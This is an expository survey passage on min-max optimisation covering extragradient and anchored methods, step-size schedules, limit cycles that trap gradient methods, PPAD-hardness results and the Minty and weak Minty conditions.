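The last iterate is slower. Golowich and colleagues proved the first rate for extragradient without strong convexity, 1/√T for ‖F‖, under the additional assumption that the derivatives of F are also Lipschitz. Later work removed this assumption. A short proof compares z with z⁺. Monotonicity for this pair gives

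⟨F(z) − F(z⁺), F(z̄)⟩ ≥ 0,

because z − z⁺ = ηF(z̄). The points z̄ and z⁺ are η‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ apart, so

‖F(z̄) − F(z⁺)‖² ≤ η²L²‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖².

Adding twice the first inequality to the second and rearranging gives

‖F(z⁺)‖² ≤ ‖F(z)‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖².

For η up to 1/L, ‖F‖ therefore never increases, so the bound 2LD/√T for the best iterate also holds for the last one. The proof that ‖F‖ never increases compares two iterates with each other, so a condition that only compares iterates with a solution is not enough to prove this.

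No fixed step size improves on this rate. Consider f = axy with a between 0 and L, starting at distance 1 from the origin. After T steps of extragradient with step size η, ‖F‖ equals a(1 − η²a² + η⁴a⁴)^(T/2). If a = 1/(η√T), this is about 0.61/(η√T), and η cannot exceed 1/L because the method would then diverge at a = L. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order for all methods that apply the same linear update at every step to problems with linear F. Extragradient converges exponentially fast on any single game axy, but the value of a that makes it slowest changes with T.

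Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method also converge faster when the objective is strongly convex-strongly concave with constant μ. They then need on the order of L/μ steps to reduce the error by a given factor, while GDA needs on the order of (L/μ)².

### Anchoring

An anchored method pulls the players back towards their starting point z₀ at every step, with a strength that fades over time. The idea goes back to Halpern's 1967 work on fixed points. Yoon and Ryu describe a continuous version,

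dz/dt = −F(z) + (z₀ − z)/t.

On xy we can solve the anchored dynamics exactly. The anchored player's position at time t is the average of an unanchored player's positions up to time t, if both start at the same point. The unanchored player circles the solution at distance 1, but its average position is within 2/t of the solution, so the anchored player is too. This averaging identity holds for every linear F. For nonlinear F, a different proof gives a similar rate for the last iterate.

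Yoon and Ryu combined anchoring with extragradient in a method they call extra anchored gradient:

z̄ = z + β(z₀ − z) − αF(z),
z⁺ = z + β(z₀ − z) − αF(z̄),

where β = 1/(k + 2) at step k. With a step size α that falls from 0.618/L towards about 0.437/L, they proved that

‖F(zₖ)‖² ≤ 27L²D²/((k + 1)(k + 2)),

so ‖F‖ at the last iterate falls like 1/k instead of 1/√k.

Their proof follows the quantity

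Vₖ = Aₖ‖F(zₖ)‖² + (k + 1)⟨F(zₖ), zₖ − z₀⟩,

where Aₖ grows like k². They first show that Vₖ never increases, which uses monotonicity between consecutive iterates. Then they split zₖ − z₀ into (zₖ − z*) + (z* − z₀). Monotonicity makes the product with the first part non-negative, and the product with the second is at least −‖F(zₖ)‖D. What remains has the form k²‖F‖² ≤ constant + k‖F‖D, up to constant factors, so ‖F‖ can be at most of order 1/k.

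They also proved that this order is optimal, using bilinear games with a symmetric matrix A, plus linear terms, as hard examples. After k gradients, each player's position is a combination of b, Ab, …, Aᵏ⁻¹b for a fixed vector b. The gradient there depends on λp(λ) at the eigenvalues λ of A, for some polynomial p of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. No such polynomial keeps |λp(λ)| below L/(k + 1) for every λ from −L to L. For even k, the worst-case ‖F‖ is therefore at least LD/(k + 1). The bound also covers methods that update x and y separately, such as alternating GDA.

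Anchoring also works without the trial step. Ryu, Yuan and Yin proposed anchored GDA in 2019,

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − αₜF(zₜ) + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ),

and proved rates for ‖F‖ that come arbitrarily close to 1/√t without reaching it. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, closed the gap with αₜ = 1/(L√(t + γ)) and βₜ = γ/(t + γ), for any γ ≥ 2. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

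These step sizes work because the pull βₜ is stronger than GDA's outward drift, which increases the squared distance to the solution z* by a fraction of at most αₜ²L² = 1/(t + γ) per step. The proof first uses monotonicity between each iterate and z* to show that the iterates stay within √12·D of z*. It then uses monotonicity between consecutive iterates to show that they differ by at most a constant divided by t. Solving the update formula for F(zₜ) and applying these two bounds gives the rate.

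The rates leave out constants, which differ greatly. The next table shows the upper bounds the theorems guarantee on ‖F‖ at the last iterate after 10,000 gradient evaluations, when L = 1 and D = 1. At the starting point, ‖F‖ is at most 1.

| Method | Rate | Guaranteed ‖F‖ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchored GDA, γ = 2 | 1/√T | 1.9 |
| Extragradient, η = 1/√2 | 1/√T | 0.028 |
| Extra anchored gradient | 1/T | 0.0010 |
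| Lower bound for gradient methods | 1/T | 0.0001 |

The guarantee for anchored GDA is still weaker than the trivial bound at the start. This is because the constants in the proof are loose, and it does not mean that the method makes no progress.

With constraints, the tangent residual replaces ‖F‖ as the error measure. It is the length of −F(z) after removing the part that points out of the permitted set. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion*, proved the 1/T rate for a constrained version of extra anchored gradient, which also tolerates some non-monotonicity. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the 1/√T rate of anchored GDA to the constrained setting. They treat the effect of the projection as an extra vector added to F. Since projecting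 two points never moves them farther apart, the unconstrained proof carries over almost unchanged.

### Varying the step size

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* that varying the step size can also speed up extragradient without an anchor when the function is linear in each player's variables. On axy, a step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η²a² + η⁴a⁴. Short steps make little progress when a is small, and steps longer than 1/a increase the distance. Their schedule therefore uses mostly short steps and occasionally a very long one. The fraction of steps more than s times as long as the shortest is roughly s^(−3/2). With a larger share of long steps, the increases would outweigh the decreases.

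The longest of T steps is then about T^(2/3) times the shortest, which is enough to make progress on games where a is as small as T^(−2/3). As a result, ‖F‖ at the last iterate falls at a rate of T^(−2/3+ε) for any ε > 0. Wu and colleagues proved that no schedule with equal trial and update steps can do essentially better. If the trial step is instead a fixed multiple of the update step, and longer than it, the rate improves to T^(−1+ε), almost the optimal rate of the anchored methods. The schedule is deterministic and doesn't require choosing T in advance.

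GDA itself can converge if some of its steps go backwards. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, introduced "slingshot" schedules. On xy, x first takes a normal step of size h while y takes a step of size −h, and then they swap:

x₁ = x − hy,  y₁ = y − hx,
x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = (1 − h²)x,  y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = (1 − h²)y.

From (1, 0) with h = 0.5, the first step moves the point to (1, −0.5), which is farther from the solution, and the second moves it to (0.75, 0). With h = 1, the method reaches the solution in two steps from any starting point.

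GDA needs some negative steps to converge on xy. A step with step sizes α for x and β for y multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, which is below 1 only if α and β have opposite signs. The step sizes also have to change over time, because if α and β are constant and have opposite signs, one eigenvalue of the update is 1 + √(−αβ), and the iterates diverge along its eigenvector.

On a bilinear game, the forward and backward steps together equal one step of gradient descent on ½‖∇f‖², with step size h². Both players lower the same function, so they no longer cycle. On other functions the method can stall, because the two steps cancel exactly where the gradient of f is constant. For general convex-concave functions, Shugart and Altschuler therefore let one player step by h and then stay still, while the other steps by −h and then h. A coin toss decides which player does which. In expectation, two such steps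 are approximately a half-length GDA step plus a step that lowers ‖∇f‖².

For h below 1/(3L), they proved that the expected value of ‖F‖², averaged over T pairs of steps, is at most 2D²/(h²(1 − 3Lh)T). This bounds the best iterate but not the last. In the setting of the last table, with h = 2/9, the bound corresponds to a root-mean-square ‖F‖ of about 0.16. Their proof does not extend to all monotone operators, because it directly uses the convexity of f in x and its concavity in y, and a general operator has no division into x and y.

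*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) gives a similar result for a version of alternating GDA that also undoes half of the previous move at each step. With η = 1/(5L), the average of ‖F‖² over T steps is at most 300L²D²/T, so the root mean square of ‖F‖ is at most about 0.17 in the setting of the table. On xy, the method diverges if the players update simultaneously.

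Treating x and y differently can also make the best possible method faster. The usual approach treats a convex-concave problem as a variational inequality, which keeps only the monotone operator F and ignores which variables belong to which player. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, showed that on unconstrained quadratic problems, the best gradient method for the min-max problem converges strictly faster than the best one for the corresponding variational inequality.

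## Limit cycles that trap every standard method, and computational hardness

Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method converge on xy, where GDA spirals outwards, but a small change to the function can remove this advantage. When step sizes shrink to zero, a common choice when gradients are noisy, GDA, extragradient, the optimistic gradient method and their alternating versions all follow the same differential equation in the long run (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020, *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*). If that equation has an attracting cycle, every one of these methods can end up on it.

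### One differential equation behind many methods

Write γₙ for the step size at step n. Each method has the form

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − γₙ(F(zₙ) + Wₙ),

where Wₙ is whatever separates the method from plain GDA. With exact gradients, it is as follows.

| Method | Wₙ |
| --- | --- |
| GDA | 0 |
| Proximal point | F(zₙ₊₁) − F(zₙ) |
| Extragradient | F(z̄ₙ) − F(zₙ), with z̄ₙ = zₙ − γₙF(zₙ) |
| Optimistic gradient | F(z̄ₙ) − F(zₙ), with z̄ₙ = zₙ − γₙF(z̄ₙ₋₁) |
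| Alternating GDA | 0 for x, and ∇y f(xₙ, yₙ) − ∇y f(xₙ₊₁, yₙ) for y |

In extragradient, the trial point is a distance γₙ‖F(zₙ)‖ from zₙ, so ‖Wₙ‖ is at most γₙL‖F(zₙ)‖. Similar bounds hold for the other rows. As γₙ goes to zero, so does Wₙ, and each update becomes a short step along the continuous motion dz/dt = −F(z).

Hsieh and colleagues assume that f and its gradient are Lipschitz, that ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ 0 far from the origin (so the motion does not drift outwards forever), and that the errors in the gradients average zero and have bounded variance. The step sizes must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number. Both γₙ = 1/n and γₙ = n^(−0.6) qualify, but n^(−0.6) covers continuous time much faster. On the circular orbits of xy, a million steps amount to about 100 laps with n^(−0.6) and just over two with 1/n.

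Under these assumptions, the gap between the iterates and the continuous motion over any fixed stretch of time shrinks to zero with probability 1. The iterates therefore converge to an internally chain-transitive set, which is a bounded set in which one can travel from any point to any other by following the motion and making arbitrarily small jumps along the way. Stationary points and closed orbits are both examples. When F is the gradient of a sufficiently smooth function, as in minimisation, these sets contain only stationary points.

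An attractor is a bounded set that the motion never leaves and that draws in every point from some neighbourhood. Another theorem shows that a run converges to an attractor with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if it starts close enough and its steps are small enough. A further theorem shows that the first-order methods in the table avoid unstable sets with probability 1 if the gradient noise is bounded and pushes in every direction. Unstable sets include repelling cycles and stationary points where the Jacobian of F has an eigenvalue with negative real part.

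Similar theorems for minimisation are reassuring because the attractors consist of local minima, but an attractor in a min-max problem may contain no stationary point.

The game xy has no attractor, because every circle around the origin is a closed orbit and none attracts nearby trajectories. Even the tiny term Wₙ can therefore determine where a method ends up. Extragradient multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 − γₙ² + γₙ⁴ at each step. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the product of these factors does not fall to zero. With steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance levels off at about 74% of its starting value. Extragradient reaches the solution of xy only if its steps shrink more slowly than the theorems allow.

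### An almost bilinear game with an attracting cycle

Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to xy:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε > 0.

The continuous motion is dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³). With r² = x² + y², the two xy terms cancel as before, which leaves

½ d(r²)/dt = ε(y² − y⁴).

When ε is small, r barely changes during one lap, so we can replace the right side by its average over a circle of radius r. The average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. This gives

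d(r²)/dt ≈ εr²(1 − 3r²/4).

The radius grows when r² is below 4/3 and shrinks when r² is above 4/3, so an attracting cycle lies near r² = 4/3. With ε = 0.01, a small deviation of r² from this value halves in about 11 laps. The cycle contains no stationary point, since F vanishes only at the origin. Hsieh and colleagues proved that the cycle exists for every small enough ε, and their runs of extragradient with ε = 0.01 ended up on it. (This polynomial grows too fast to satisfy their assumptions on the whole plane. But the attractor theorem only concerns the area around the cycle, and one could change f far away without affecting the motion there.)

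The same averaging shows how the step size matters. On xy, extragradient with a fixed small step η shrinks r² at a rate of about η per unit of time. Here this pull competes with the outward push of the added term:

d(r²)/dt ≈ r²(ε(1 − 3r²/4) − η).

Extragradient spirals into the origin if η is larger than ε, and settles on a cycle near r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε) if η is smaller. Step sizes that shrink to zero eventually fall below ε, and the pull toward the origin weakens as they shrink. A method can avoid this by shrinking only its update step and keeping the trial step long.

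The origin is also a bad solution. With x = 0, the function is ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), which has a local minimum at y = 0, although the second player is trying to maximise f. The origin is a local saddle point of the opposite game, in which x maximises and y minimises. Since f has no other stationary point, a method that avoids such points cannot converge on this function.

Alistair Letcher proved a similar impossibility result at about the same time. Hsieh and colleagues summarise it as showing that there are min-max games on which all "reasonable" deterministic algorithms, roughly those that do not settle at stationary points that are bad for the players, may fail to converge.

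The objective xy is the exceptional case, rather than the one with the added term. By the Kupka–Smale theorem from the 1960s, systems whose closed orbits neither attract nor repel are extremely rare, in a precise topological sense, and an arbitrarily small change can destroy such orbits. Hsieh and colleagues therefore doubt that bilinear games are a representative test for GAN training methods.

### A stable solution behind a repelling cycle

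In the perturbed game, there is no good solution to miss. The second example of Hsieh and colleagues has a stable stationary point that most runs never reach:

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

They call such solutions "forsaken". The example is easier to understand without the offset 0.45. Near the origin, f is then approximately x²/4 + xy − y²/4, so the origin is a local saddle point. The distance from it changes according to

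½ d(r²)/dt = −r²/2 + 2(x⁴ + y⁴) − (x⁶ + y⁶).

For a given r, the right side depends on the angle, but its sign is the same at every angle in the following ranges.

| r² | Direction of the motion |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.29 | towards the origin |
| 0.59 to 1.70 | away from the origin |
| above 3.42 | towards the origin |

By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded region of the plane that the motion cannot leave must contain a closed orbit if it contains no stationary point. The origin is the only stationary point here, so there is an attracting set with at least one cycle between r² = 1.70 and r² = 3.42. With time reversed, the same argument gives a repelling set that contains a cycle between r² = 0.29 and r² = 0.59. The saddle point is stable, but runs that start outside the repelling cycle move away from it.

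The offset of 0.45 shifts the stationary point to about (0.08, 0.41) and distorts the cycles, but a repelling cycle still surrounds the stationary point and an attracting cycle still surrounds both. At every point, trajectories cross the circle r² = 5/4 outwards and the circle r² = 4 inwards, and the only stationary point lies inside the smaller circle. Near the stationary point, trajectories spiral inwards, and their distance from it shrinks by about a quarter per lap. Hsieh and colleagues treat this point as the desirable solution, but it is not a local minimax point, because with x fixed the second player can raise f by moving y in either direction. The version without the offset is a cleaner example, because there the repelling cycle keeps trajectories that start outside it from reaching a local saddle point.

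Gradient noise makes the solution harder to reach. Without noise, a run that starts inside the repelling cycle spirals into the solution. With enough noise, a run that comes close to the solution can cross the repelling cycle, after which it moves outwards to the attracting one.

### Averaging, second-order methods, constant steps and Adam

Hsieh and colleagues also tested several common remedies on these two examples.

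Averaging all iterates, which works on convex-concave functions, can bring a run to a halt at a point that is not stationary.

Second-order methods use both F and its Jacobian. Symplectic gradient adjustment corrects the GDA direction with the interaction part of the Jacobian, while consensus optimisation mixes GDA with gradient descent on ½‖F‖². On the forsaken example, both methods and a third, competitive gradient descent, still ran into cycles only slightly different from the original ones. On the perturbed xy game, only consensus optimisation escaped the cycle, but it converged to the bad stationary point at the origin. Lowering ‖F‖² does not distinguish between minimising and maximising, so it treats every stationary point alike.

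With a constant step of 0.01, GDA and extragradient stayed near the attracting cycles of both examples. For the perturbed game with ε = 0.1, one of the published settings, the averaging argument gives a cycle near r² = 1.20 for extragradient and near r² = 1.47 for GDA.

Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, rescales each variable's step using running averages of past gradients. Hsieh and colleagues ran Adam and its extragradient variant with default settings. Both cycled less in the perturbed game but then converged to the origin, and neither reached the stable solution of the forsaken example.

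All of these examples have two variables. Hsieh and colleagues called it an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, and they did not claim that cycles are the main reason GAN training fails. The GANs that Berard and colleagues measured mostly rotated around stable points, but the measurements cover only the best parameters of each run, so they could have missed runs stuck on a cycle.

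### What PPAD-hardness means

Cycles defeat particular methods, so one could hope for a cleverer algorithm that avoids them. Complexity theory limits this hope for problems with constraints.

Suppose a building has 2^N rooms, each with at most one door leading in and one leading out. A short program gives the next and previous rooms for any room you name. The entrance hall has a door out but none in. If you follow the doors from there, you can never revisit a room, because it would need an extra door leading in. The path must therefore end, but it may pass through most of the rooms first, and with N = 100 there are about 10³⁰ of them.

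End-of-the-Line is the task of finding a room, other than the entrance hall, where some path begins or ends. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

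Constrained min-max problems belong to PPAD because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If f is smooth and the permitted set is convex, closed and bounded, a GDA step followed by a projection maps this set continuously into itself, so the map has at least one fixed point. The fixed points are the first-order solutions, the points that satisfy the Stampacchia inequality. A solution therefore always exists, but the theorem gives no fast way to find one.

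### The theorem of Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, call a permitted point (x, y) an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if no permitted move of length at most δ lets the first player lower f by ε or more, or the second player raise it by ε or more. Let G be the Lipschitz constant of f and L that of its gradient. The difficulty of finding one of these approximate solutions depends on how δ compares with ε.

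- If δ is below ε/G, every permitted point qualifies, since f cannot change by ε over such a short distance.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), the curvature of f changes its value by less than ε over a distance δ, so only first-order effects matter. Solutions always exist.
- If δ is comparable to the size of the permitted set, solutions need not exist, and it is NP-hard to decide whether they do. For example, (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1 has no saddle point.

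Their main theorem, which covers the middle case, is that finding an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. This holds even when f takes values between −1 and 1, the polytope lies inside the cube [0, 1]^d, and G, L, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the dimension d. The constraints may couple the players, so that one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position.

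A second theorem gives a lower bound on the number of queries, meaning requests for the value of f and its gradient at a point. In the same setting, every algorithm that learns about f only through queries needs a number of them exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and d. The number can be exponential in d even when the other three are polynomial in d. Unlike the first theorem, this one does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD.

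Minimisation is much easier than min-max optimisation. Gradient descent with step 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L) per step. If f stays between −B and B, the gradient norm can therefore exceed ε in at most 4BL/ε² steps, whatever the dimension. GDA has no function that decreases at every step. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) describes GDA as a pure fixed-point problem for this reason, whereas gradient descent solves a fixed-point problem and a local search problem at once.

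### Separate constraints for each player

In most applications, each player has a separate set of choices. A GAN's generator, for example, does not restrict the parameters of its discriminator. Daskalakis and colleagues needed the coupled constraints for their proof, and a simplified version of the argument shows why. Take a variational inequality with an operator H whose solutions are hard to find, and let

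f(x, y) = ⟨H(x), x − y⟩,

with constraints that keep x and y close together. The gradient in y is −H(x). The gradient in x is H(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraints keep small. The first player moves against the gradient and the second player moves along it, so both move in the direction −H(x). The pair behaves like a single point that solves the variational inequality for H.

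Coupled constraints can make min-max optimisation hard even for very simple functions. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard for bilinear f when the two players face different constraints. It was therefore unclear whether the hardness came from the function or the constraints.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled this question in February 2026 by proving that finding an approximate first-order solution is PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from the cube [0, 1]^d, even if L, G, 1/ε and the range of f are polynomial in d. The proof was difficult because nothing now keeps x near y. If f rewards one player for staying close, it rewards the other for moving away.

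Their proof therefore combines two hard problems: assigning consistent values to a circuit of logic gates with feedback loops, and solving a linear variational inequality. Each node of the circuit gets a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables, and has the value 1 if the blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together. When a gate should output 1, it switches on a term built from the variational inequality. At any solution of the min-max problem, the gate's two output blocks are then either far apart, which is the correct output, or close together, which gives a solution of the variational inequality. So an algorithm that solves the min-max problem always solves one of the two hard problems.

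Each node also affects the gates it feeds into, which distorts the gradients of its own variables. To counter this, Bernasconi and Castiglioni give every node many copies of its variables, each with a different quadratic correction. The range of the corrections grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the distortion grows only logarithmically. With enough copies, some corrections nearly cancel the distortion.

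This theorem assumes that the algorithm receives a program for f, and it rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD-complete problems are hard. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved an unconditional version by adding to the circuit a gate that answers queries about a hidden function. If ε is at most a suitable inverse power of d, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. The bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries, and for those that use derivatives of any fixed order. The next table compares this result with results for easier problems, assuming that f and its gradient have Lipschitz constant 1 and that each player chooses from a separate bounded set.

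| Problem | Target | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex-concave min-max | global solution | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) are enough |
| Nonconvex minimisation | first-order solution | about 1/ε² are enough |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | local solution | polynomial in d and 1/ε are enough |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave min-max | first-order solution | exponential in d are necessary, for ε at an inverse power of d |

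The bound does not settle the case where ε stays constant as d grows. For instance, it does not rule out an algorithm that needs about d^(1/ε) queries.

Min-max problems can be hard even for functions much simpler than the ones in these proofs, which encode whole circuits and arguably look nothing like a training loss. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions on the cube in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, even if no variable appears squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. For a quadratic f, F is linear apart from a constant, so without constraints one can find a stationary point, if one exists, by solving linear equations. On the cube, the hard part is finding which variables are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between, and d variables have 3^d possible patterns. These are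 worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular GAN is hard to train.

The problem is easier in low dimensions. If each player controls a single number between 0 and 1, an algorithm can check a fine grid of points, and the number of points grows only polynomially with 1/ε. But Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that even in this case every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an ε-approximate fixed point of projected GDA. For ε = 10⁻¹², that is on the order of a million queries, whereas bisection, which finds a zero of a one-variable function by repeatedly halving an interval, takes about 40. They also proved that the problem is hard for CLS, the class of problems that belong both to PPAD and to PLS, its counterpart for local search. An algorithm given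 a program for f is therefore unlikely to run in time polynomial in log(1/ε).

### Problems without constraints

The 2026 proofs all use bounded sets, but the weak Minty condition is usually applied to unconstrained problems. Diakonikolas and colleagues expected similar hardness there, because one can typically place a hard bounded problem inside an unbounded space. But they could cite a proof only for general Lipschitz operators. For these, finding a point where ‖F(z)‖ is small is the same as finding an approximate fixed point of the map z − F(z), which is PPAD-hard and can take exponentially many queries, even when an exact solution exists. Min-max operators have a special form, so this result does not automatically apply to them.

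A simple attempt to carry it over sets f(x, y) = ⟨y, H(x)⟩ for any smooth operator H, but the usual assumptions of the field generally exclude this f. The gradient in y is H(x), so every approximate stationary point of f gives an approximate zero of H, and stationary points of f are at least as hard to find as zeros of H. However, the gradient in x is linear in y. If H is not linear, this gradient can change ever faster with x as y grows, so the gradient of f generally has no finite Lipschitz constant L on the whole space.

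*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that, even for minimisation, finding approximate stationary points of smooth, bounded functions without constraints is PLS-complete in two or more dimensions and provably harder than finding them with constraints.

All of these lower bounds are for general smooth functions, and extra structure can make the problem easier. General variational inequalities are PPAD-hard even when F is linear and ε is a constant. But if F is Lipschitz and satisfies the Minty condition, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves them on bounded convex sets in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

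## The Minty and weak Minty conditions

For a bound on the best iterate, the extragradient proof needs monotonicity only to ensure that ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ is not negative at the trial points. One can assume this inequality directly, whatever the shape of f. With Z again the set of permitted points, a point z* in Z is a Minty solution if

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z,

and the Minty condition holds if such a point exists.

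The Stampacchia inequality has F(z*) in place of F(z), so it constrains F only at z*. The Minty inequality requires that −F(z) not point away from z* at any point z in Z. Traditionally, as Diakonikolas and colleagues also mention, Stampacchia solutions are called "strong" and Minty solutions "weak". These names are confusing because, for continuous F, the Minty inequality is harder to satisfy.

### Minty's lemma

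A lemma named after George Minty connects the two inequalities. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove its two halves separately:

- If F is continuous and Z is convex, every Minty solution is a Stampacchia solution.
- If F is monotone, every Stampacchia solution is a Minty solution.

To prove the first half, take any z in Z and any t with 0 < t < 1. The point w = z* + t(z − z*) lies in Z because Z is convex. The Minty inequality at w is t⟨F(w), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0, and dividing by t gives ⟨F(w), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, w approaches z*, so F(w) approaches F(z*) by continuity, and therefore ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. The result can fail without continuity. If F(x) = x except that F(0) = 1, then 0 is a Minty solution but not a Stampacchia solution.

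For the second half, write

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ = ⟨F(z) − F(z*), z − z*⟩ + ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩.

The first term on the right is not negative because F is monotone, and the second is not negative because z* is a Stampacchia solution.

Without monotonicity, a problem can have Stampacchia solutions but no Minty solution. *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* (Zhao, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, which corresponds to minimising −x²/2. The Stampacchia solutions are −1, 0 and 1. At x = 1, the descent direction −F(x) points away from 0 and −1, and at x = −1 it points away from 1, so none of the three is a Minty solution.

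The same can happen without constraints. For f = −x² + 5xy − y², the direction −F(z) points away from the origin at (1, 0), so the origin is not a Minty solution. By the lemma, any Minty solution must be stationary, and the origin is the only stationary point, so f has no Minty solution.

### What the Minty condition covers

In plain minimisation of a function h, F is the gradient ∇h, and ⟨∇h(x), x − x*⟩ is the slope of h at x along the ray from x* through x, multiplied by the distance from x* to x. The Minty condition therefore holds at a minimiser x* exactly when h never decreases along any ray from x*. *On Star Monotone Operators* (Khanh and Lara, 2026) studies the condition under the name "star monotone".

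- A quasiconvex function is one whose sublevel sets (the points where h is at most some given value) are all convex. Such a function cannot decrease along a ray that starts at a minimiser.
- A star-convex function satisfies the convexity inequality between one centre x* and every other point, but not necessarily between other pairs. An example is |x|(1 − e^(−|x|)), which is convex near 0 and concave beyond |x| = 2.

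The star-convex case carries over to min-max problems. Suppose that f is concave in y and star-convex in x with the same centre x* for every y, and that (x*, y*) is stationary. Then

⟨∇x f(x, y), x − x*⟩ ≥ f(x, y) − f(x*, y),
−⟨∇y f(x, y), y − y*⟩ ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x, y).

Adding the two lines gives ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x*, y). The right side is nonnegative because (x*, y*) is a saddle point under these assumptions.

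Diakonikolas and colleagues also list quasiconvex-concave functions among those that satisfy the Minty condition, as do Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*. This is not true in general. Consider

f(x, y) = x²/(1 + x²) + yG(x) − y²/2, with G(x) = ½(x/(1 + x²) + arctan x).

The derivative of f in x is (2x + y)/(1 + x²)². For every y, f therefore decreases until x = −y/2 and increases afterwards, so it is quasiconvex in x. It is also concave in y, and its only stationary point is the origin. But at (10, 0.4) the operator F is about (0.002, −0.385), and its inner product with (10, 0.4) is about −0.13. The Minty condition therefore fails, even if y is restricted to between −1 and 1, where F is Lipschitz.

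The proof for star-convex functions fails here because quasiconvexity constrains only the sign of the first player's term, not its size. At x = 10 the function is almost flat in x, so the first player's term is too small to offset the second player's negative term.

The Minty condition also rules out the attracting cycles of the previous section. Under the continuous motion dz/dt = −F(z), half the squared distance to z* changes at the rate −⟨F(z), z − z*⟩. The Minty condition makes this rate zero or negative, so the distance never increases and must be constant on a cycle. A trajectory that starts slightly closer to z* would have to move away from z* to approach the cycle, which is impossible.

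### The weak Minty condition

The weak Minty condition of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows some movement in the wrong direction. For some ρ ≥ 0, a stationary point z* must satisfy

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for every z.

With ρ = 0 this is the Minty condition, and a larger ρ allows more problems. The definition requires z* to be stationary because the proof of Minty's lemma fails when ρ > 0. After division by t, the right side is −ρ‖F(w)‖²/t. If F(z*) is not zero, this tends to minus infinity as t → 0, so the inequality gives no information about z*.

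The inequality has a simple geometric meaning. Moving everything to one side gives

⟨F(z), z + ρF(z) − z*⟩ ≥ 0.

Under the weak Minty condition, the solution z* lies on the plane through z + ρF(z) perpendicular to F(z), or on the side towards which −F(z) points. The Minty condition is the case ρ = 0, where the plane passes through z, so z* is never behind players who move along −F(z). When ρ > 0, the plane is shifted backwards by ρ‖F(z)‖, so z* can be behind the players by at most that distance, measured along F(z).

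If F has Lipschitz constant L, the condition also limits the angle between the players' direction and the line to z*. Since F(z*) = 0, ‖F(z)‖ is at most L‖z − z*‖, and the cosine of this angle is

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩/(‖F(z)‖·‖z − z*‖) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖/‖z − z*‖ ≥ −ρL.

The angle is at most about 97 degrees when ρL = 1/8 and at most 120 degrees when ρL = 1/2. The product ρL is a better measure than ρ alone of how far a problem is from satisfying the Minty condition, because multiplying f by a constant or changing the unit of length does not change ρL.

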